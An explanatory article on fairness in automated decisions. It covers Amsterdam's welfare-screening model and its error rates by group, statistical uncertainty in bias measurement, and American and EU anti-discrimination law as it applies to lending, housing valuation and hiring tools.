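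All this research depends on knowing how decisions change people's prospects. When this is unknown, some methods learn it by making random decisions and observing the results, which would be hard to justify for bail decisions.

### Amsterdam's welfare screening pilot

Amsterdam tried to enforce a fairness measure on real decisions. In 2019 the city began to design Smart Check, a model that would pick out welfare applications for investigation. Investigators can demand bank statements and visit applicants at home. More than half of these investigations found no wrongdoing, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find more errors. It trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, using 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and earlier benefits, and left out gender, nationality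 and age.

The city decided to equalise the share of each whole group that the model wrongly flagged, so that every group would bear the same burden of needless investigations. This measure is neither independence, which counts everyone flagged, nor separation, which looks at wrongly flagged people as a share of those who needed no investigation. The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports obtained results for the original model:

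| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch | Related criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of the group | 34.6% | 53.0% | Independence |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the group | 13.7% | 17.7% | The city's measure |
| Wrongly flagged, among those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% | Separation |
| Wrongly flagged, among those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% | Sufficiency |

The gap is much smaller on the city's measure than on the one related to separation. The figures imply that 53% of Dutch applicants and 40% of non-Dutch applicants needed no investigation, so a smaller share of non-Dutch applicants could be wrongly flagged. If the model had wrongly flagged 14% of all applicants in each group, it would still have flagged 35% of the non-Dutch applicants who needed no investigation, compared with 26% of the Dutch ones.

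The original model also wrongly flagged applicants with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one. To correct this, the city reweighted the training data. Among applications that had needed investigation, it gave more weight to Western applicants and less to non-Western ones. Among the rest, it did the opposite. The retrained model wrongly flagged almost the same share of each group. But the correction widened the gap between the two groups in how often a flag was wrong, and widened the gap between full-time parents and other applicants, which the city had not tried to correct.

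In 2023 the city used the corrected model on live applications for several months. It wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. The original model had wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants and men more often. Like the corrected model, caseworkers had been more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals when the city tested their decisions earlier.

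Accounts of the model's performance differ. Lighthouse Reports found that the number of investigations rose, while the chance of an investigation finding a problem barely changed. The city's project history on openresearch.amsterdam reports that the model seemed to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, but that the analysis of bias was inconclusive. The city had been more confident before the pilot results, and its entry in the national Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, still describes the model as treating groups more equally than existing practice on almost every sensitive characteristic.

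The alderman responsible ended the project in November 2023 because the city could not be certain of preventing discrimination, and the city council agreed the following April. A council of benefit recipients and their advocates had called for the project to end in March 2022. It argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so processing so much personal data was disproportionate. That objection would have applied even if the model had the same error rates in every group.

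### Why corrections fail in practice

Part of Amsterdam's problem was that live applications differed from the training data. Investigators had found problems in more than half of the training cases, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people on benefits. This difference could explain why the model flagged too many people, and a higher threshold would have helped. It doesn't explain why the bias changed direction, and Lighthouse Reports could not establish what caused that change.

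A correction designed for one population can overshoot in another. The lender with the two-valued score used a lottery to give both groups a true positive rate of 53% and a false positive rate of 20%. If the share of group b with the higher score later doubles to one third and the lender keeps the same rules, group b's true positive rate rises to 72% and its false positive rate to 25%. Good applicants from group a are then at a disadvantage. To prevent this, the lender has to keep re-estimating its error rates, but it may wait months or years to learn who repaid.

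**Small groups** make it hard to tell whether a disparity is real. If a model wrongly flagged 11% of 500 women and 9% of 500 men, the rate for women would be 22% higher. But the gap of two percentage points would be about the size of its standard error, so chance alone could easily produce it.

Many tools for measuring fairness report a single figure for each disparity without showing this uncertainty. *fairmetrics* (Smith, Gao and Gronsbell, 2025) introduced software that adds confidence intervals. In its example, a model predicted which of 1,076 hospital patients would die within 28 days. The model missed 38% of the deaths among women and 62% of those among men, and the 95% confidence interval for the gap ran from 9 to 39 percentage points. The positive predictive values looked similar, at 62% for women and 66% for men. But the interval for their difference ran from 21 points lower for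 women to 13 points higher, so the data could not rule out a large difference. The software compares only two groups at a time, because researchers have not agreed on how to measure fairness across more.

Uncertainty also affects the correction. To estimate a true positive rate of 80% to within five points, a lender needs outcomes for about 250 people who would repay. In group b, where 30% would repay, that means more than 800 applicants. If the lender has fewer, thresholds that equalise the rates in its records may leave a substantial gap among new applicants.

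**Inferred group membership** adds another source of error. In the Federal Reserve data, race came from Social Security records in which people had reported it themselves. Many lenders have no such information and estimate it from names and addresses. A common method, Bayesian improved surname geocoding, combines the two using Bayes' rule:

P(A = a | surname, area) ∝ P(A = a | surname) × P(area | A = a)

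Suppose that 60% of people with an applicant's surname belong to group b and 40% to group a, and that 2% of group b but 0.5% of group a live in the applicant's area. The odds that the applicant belongs to group b are 0.6 × 2 to 0.4 × 0.5, or 6 to 1, which is a probability of 86%. The calculation assumes that within each group, surnames are unrelated to where people live.

Wrong guesses about people's groups can hide a disparity. If an auditor of the original loan decisions assigns a random fifth of each group to the other, the acceptance rates appear to be 52% and 42%, and the measured gap shrinks from 18 points to 11.

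Guesses about group membership can also exaggerate a gap in acceptance rates, because the errors are rarely random. Members of group b who live in areas where most people belong to group a are the most likely to be misclassified, and they may also be richer than the rest of their group. Suppose the lender accepts 60% of the misclassified members of group b and 40% of the misclassified members of group a, while the overall rates stay the same. The auditor would then find acceptance rates of 60% and 34%, a gap of 26 points. A lender that used such guesses to set thresholds would equalise acceptance rates between the guessed groups but could leave the real groups unequal. Asking a sample of applicants to report their own group would help show how inaccurate the guesses are, if the people who answer resemble those who don't.

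## What do anti-discrimination laws ask for?

American federal law and European Union law prohibit certain ways of treating people and certain unjustified effects. Neither requires a model to satisfy independence or separation. Courts decide whether a disparity is justified, and a gap in acceptance rates or error rates can be evidence but is rarely enough to decide a case.

American law recognises two forms of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of race, sex or another protected characteristic. *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*, issued by the attorneys general of 14 states in September 2026, gives the example of a policy that women cannot be police officers. Deliberately using postcode as a stand-in for race is also disparate treatment. Disparate impact means that a neutral rule disproportionately harms one group without adequate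 justification, whether or not the harm was intended. The Supreme Court recognised disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), which concerned an employer's high school diploma requirement.

A disparate-impact case about hiring has three steps:

1. The applicants show that a particular practice causes a disparity.
2. The employer shows that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
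3. The applicants can still win by showing that a different practice would serve the employer's purpose with less disparity, and that the employer refuses to adopt it.

Housing cases follow similar steps. If the lender in the loan example faced such a claim, applicants from group b would point out that it accepts 56% of group a and 38% of group b. The lender would answer that its model predicts repayment, since it accepts 80% of applicants who would repay and 20% of those who would default.

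The applicants would then need an alternative. Suppose adding rent payments to the model raised the true positive rate in group b from 80% to 90% and changed nothing else. The lender would accept 41% of group b, making 30 more good loans and no more bad ones, and would struggle to justify keeping the old model. But the old model satisfied separation and the new one doesn't, because good applicants now have a better chance of acceptance in group b than in group a. Neither model satisfies independence. The new model can do better on the legal test while failing both statistical criteria because the legal test compares a model with the available alternatives, whereas the criteria compare it with a fixed standard.

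### The four-fifths rule

The best-known numerical threshold comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four US federal agencies adopted in 1978. The guidelines generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is less than four fifths of the highest group's rate. The rule resembles a relaxed form of independence, but a ratio below 0.8 only opens an inquiry, which an employer can answer by showing that the selection method is valid for the job.

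A more accurate model can have a worse ratio of acceptance rates. The loan model's ratio is 0.68. A perfect predictor would accept 60% of group a and 30% of group b, so its ratio would be 0.5, but the predictor would be much easier to justify.

A ratio above 0.8 doesn't rule out adverse impact either. Under the guidelines, a smaller difference can count as adverse impact if it is significant in both statistical and practical terms, and a larger one may not if it rests on very few people. If an employer hires 5 of 10 men and 3 of 10 women, the ratio is 0.6, but the gap is less than one standard error and could easily be due to chance. If it hires 50% of 10,000 men and 45% of 10,000 women, the ratio is 0.9, but the gap is about seven standard errors. Vendors of hiring software who treat 0.8 as a hard limit may therefore reject methods that an employer could defend and approve others that it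 would have to explain.

The guidelines also define unfairness in terms of outcomes. Under this definition, a test is unfair if one group characteristically scores lower and the difference is not reflected in job performance. This is similar to the definitions psychologists were debating at the time, but it is too imprecise to settle whether separation or sufficiency is required.

In *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015), the Supreme Court held that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate-impact claims, but that a plaintiff must identify a policy that causes the disparity and cannot rely on a statistical imbalance alone. The Court worried that defendants would otherwise adopt racial quotas to avoid being sued.

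### Why separate thresholds may be unlawful

The simplest way to equalise acceptance or error rates is to give each group its own threshold. But two applicants with the same score may then get different decisions because they belong to different groups, which looks like disparate treatment.

In 1991, Congress prohibited employers from using different cutoff scores on employment tests, or adjusting the results, on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) has no such provision about scores, but it prohibits discrimination on these grounds in any aspect of a credit transaction. A lender that openly lowered its threshold for one race would therefore take a serious legal risk, even if its purpose was to help a disadvantaged group.

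ECOA makes an exception for special purpose credit programmes, which lend to people who would otherwise be denied credit or offered worse terms. Some of these programmes selected borrowers by race or sex. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes most of the regulations under ECOA, has now banned this in *12 CFR Part 1002*.

Discarding the results of a test can be unlawful too. When New Haven, Connecticut, tested firefighters for promotion to captain in 2003, 64% of white candidates and 37.5% of black candidates passed, a ratio of 0.59. The city feared a disparate-impact suit and threw out the results. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled that throwing them out was disparate treatment, because the city lacked strong evidence that it would have lost such a suit.

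The same judgment left employers free to consider, before giving a test, how to design it to give people of every race a fair opportunity. This suggests that developers can more safely compare several models that don't use the group as an input, and choose the one with the smallest disparity among those that predict about equally well. Enforcing a criterion during training falls in between, since the developer uses group membership to build the model but not to decide individual cases. Courts have said little about how the law applies to this. Cook County's covariance penalty avoids the problem because it depends on sale prices, not race.

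### The federal rule on automated valuations

Automated valuation models (AVMs) used for mortgages have had their own federal rule since 1 October 2025. Federal Register's *Quality Control Standards for Automated Valuation Models* (2024) sets out what lenders, and firms that issue securities backed by mortgages, must do. They need policies and controls to ensure that their AVMs meet five standards:

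1. Estimates that deserve a high degree of confidence
2. Safeguards against tampering with the data
3. An effort to prevent conflicts of interest
4. Tests and reviews of randomly chosen samples
5. Compliance with nondiscrimination laws

Congress required all but the last of these in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 and allowed regulators to add others. Six agencies added the standard on nondiscrimination.

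They did not prescribe a fairness measure. A lender could test for either separation or sufficiency. In the two-neighbourhood example, Model 1 would pass only the sufficiency test and Model 2 only the separation test. Two lenders could therefore examine the same AVM in good faith and disagree about whether it had a problem.

Some commenters on the draft rule were unsure how to apply the nondiscrimination standard and suggested the agencies might need to give more guidance. Others proposed an independent body to test AVMs, or argued that the rule should apply to the companies that build them, since lenders don't control how the models work. The agencies replied that lenders could work with developers and outside testers, and that a flexible rule would suit lenders of different sizes and keep up with new technology. They added that nondiscrimination laws already applied to appraisals and AVMs.

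The rule covers decisions such as whether to grant a mortgage on someone's main home or change its terms. It doesn't cover a lender's monitoring of existing loans or the valuations that counties use to set property tax.

Because the fifth standard refers to other laws, it is only as strict as they are. An AVM that undervalues homes in black neighbourhoods without using race might violate a law against disparate impact, but not a law that prohibits only disparate treatment. The standard's requirements for lenders therefore depend partly on a wider dispute over disparate impact.

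### The dispute over disparate impact in 2026

On 23 April 2025 President Trump issued Executive Order 14281, which made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible. Agencies have since changed or proposed to change many of their rules, but their power to do so differs from law to law:

| Law | Field | Disparate-impact claims in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Title VII of the Civil Rights Act | Employment | Congress wrote them into the statute in 1991 |
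| Fair Housing Act | Housing, including mortgages and appraisals | The Supreme Court recognised them in 2015, and the housing department proposed removing its own rules in January 2026 |
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Credit | A CFPB rule in force since July 2026 rejects them, opponents have sued and the Supreme Court has not ruled |

The order's main argument is that equal treatment guarantees equal opportunity, not equal outcomes. According to the order, as quoted by HUD (2026), disparate-impact liability creates a "near insurmountable presumption of discrimination" wherever outcomes differ. That overstates the law, since a plaintiff has to show what caused the disparity and the defendant can justify the policy. But defending a policy in court is expensive, so a firm might still prefer to equalise outcomes across groups, which is the danger the Supreme Court described in 2015.

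The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) gave further reasons for removing its rules. It had adopted them in 2013, replaced them in 2020 with a version that a court blocked before it took effect, and reinstated them in 2023. HUD argues that case law has changed and that courts should interpret the Fair Housing Act themselves. It cites *Loper Bright* (2024), in which the Supreme Court held that judges need not defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute.

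People could still bring claims if the rules were removed, but Georgetown Law's *What HUD's Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice* argues that litigation would become more complex and the law harder to enforce. Enforcement was already under strain. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *2026 Fair Housing Trends Report* counts 20,805 housing discrimination complaints handled by local fair housing groups and the Justice Department in 2025, down from 24,001 in 2024. The alliance warns that the drop does not mean discrimination fell, and says that attempts to cut funding forced some groups to close temporarily.

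**The CFPB's rule**, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), goes further and denies that ECOA allows disparate-impact claims at all. When the Supreme Court has allowed such claims under other laws, it has looked for language about effects as well as intentions, and the CFPB finds none in ECOA. Regulators had accepted the claims since 1977, based on reports that congressional committees wrote when Congress expanded the law.

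Opponents think those reports are good evidence of what Congress meant. The Senate's 1976 report said courts and agencies could look at the effects of a lender's practices, and named *Griggs* as a guide. The National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* adds that Congress, courts and regulators had consistently supported this reading for 50 years. Most of the roughly 64,500 comments on the proposal opposed it, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026).

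The rule took effect on 21 July 2026. On 29 October the National Urban League and a Massachusetts group of community developers sued to overturn it (Rouzer, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, 2026). This was the second such suit, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*. According to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026), it is unclear whether courts will accept the CFPB's reading. The outcome is harder to predict because, after *Loper Bright*, judges no longer have to defer to the CFPB or HUD.

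For now, a lender's legal risk depends on the type of loan. A mortgage lender can still face a disparate-impact claim under the Fair Housing Act, whatever happens to the CFPB's rule. A lender that offers only car loans or credit cards faces less risk under federal law, but state law may still apply.

The 14 attorneys general stressed this last point in their guidance. They argued that neither the president nor an agency can rewrite a statute, and said they would keep enforcing the laws. They also defended disparate impact, arguing that it removes barriers that serve no purpose and can expose intentional discrimination disguised as a neutral rule. The guidance creates no new duties, and they accepted that a disparity may be justified, for example by the specific needs of a business in hiring.

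The 21st Century ROAD to Housing Act became law on 11 July 2026 after President Trump neither signed nor vetoed it, according to Ripon Advance's *Hill's bipartisan, bicameral housing expansion package becomes law* (2026). The act is mainly intended to increase the supply of housing. In November, a Cincinnati radio programme, WVXU's *Will new federal law help reduce appraisal discrimination?* (2026), discussed the Appraisal Modernization Act.

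### Indirect discrimination in the European Union

EU law has a similar concept of indirect discrimination. Under the Race Equality Directive of 2000, it occurs when an apparently neutral rule puts people of one racial or ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage. Such a rule is lawful only if it has a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it. The directive covers jobs, education and services offered to the public, including housing. Separate directives cover sex and other characteristics.

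The burden of proof differs from that in American law. Once a claimant establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the defendant must prove that there was none. A lender would therefore have to show that its model was necessary, whereas an American claimant has to show that a less discriminatory alternative exists.

EU law has no equivalent of the four-fifths rule. In *Seymour-Smith* (1999), the EU's Court of Justice considered a British rule that only people with two years in a job could claim unfair dismissal. In 1985, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met this condition, a ratio of 0.89. The court said that these figures alone did not appear to show a large enough gap to suggest sex discrimination, but that a smaller gap could do so if it persisted for a long time.

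A case from Bulgaria is closer to the problem of valuing houses by neighbourhood. An electricity company put its meters six or seven metres above the ground in a mostly Roma district, but no higher than 1.7 metres elsewhere. It said people in the district had tampered with them. In *CHEZ* (2015), the court held that a shopkeeper there could claim discrimination on grounds of ethnic origin even though she was not Roma. By the same reasoning, a white owner in a mostly minority neighbourhood might be able to challenge a practice that lowered valuations there because of the residents' ethnicity.

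The EU also restricts explicit use of group membership, even when it improves predictions. In *Test-Achats* (2011), the court struck down an exemption that let insurers charge men and women different premiums based on accurate statistics. Insurers may still use neutral facts that correlate with sex, so the ruling doesn't require equal average premiums. Employers may take some positive action to help an under-represented group, but in *Abrahamsson* (2000) the court rejected a Swedish rule that could require a university to appoint a less qualified candidate of the under-represented sex. Separate thresholds for each group could be open to the same objection.

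The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, adds duties for developers of systems that it classes as high-risk. These systems include those that assess people's creditworthiness or select job applicants, but not those that value property. Under Article 10, developers must examine their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and reduce them. The data must also be relevant and sufficiently representative. The article doesn't specify which groups' error rates or acceptance rates should match, or how closely.

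Article 10 does make testing easier. EU data protection law generally restricts the use of sensitive data such as ethnic origin, which developers need in order to measure either criterion. The act lets developers of high-risk systems use such data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, provided that other data would not be enough and that they delete the sensitive data afterwards. Article 10's duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring and hiring.

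### New York City's impact ratio

New York City is unusual in naming a statistic. Its Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, covers software that substantially assists or replaces human judgement in hiring and promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it within the past year, and must publish a summary of the results. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two:

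impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

This is the same ratio as in the four-fifths rule, but the law sets no minimum. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, though it may then have to defend itself under other laws. Requiring ratios for combinations of sex and race is a strength, because it would expose a tool that, like the lender in the earlier example, selected only black men and white women. The ratio for black women would be zero.

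If the tool scores people instead of selecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the overall median. This can miss large differences elsewhere in the distribution. If scores followed the pattern of the earlier insurance premiums, with one group's scores all close to the median and the other's either very high or very low, the impact ratio would be 1, but an employer that interviewed only the top scorers would interview nobody from the first group.

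The ratio also doesn't take into account how well anyone would do the job, so it can't show whether the tool violates separation. Separation would be hard to test anyway, because employers see the job performance of only the people they hire.
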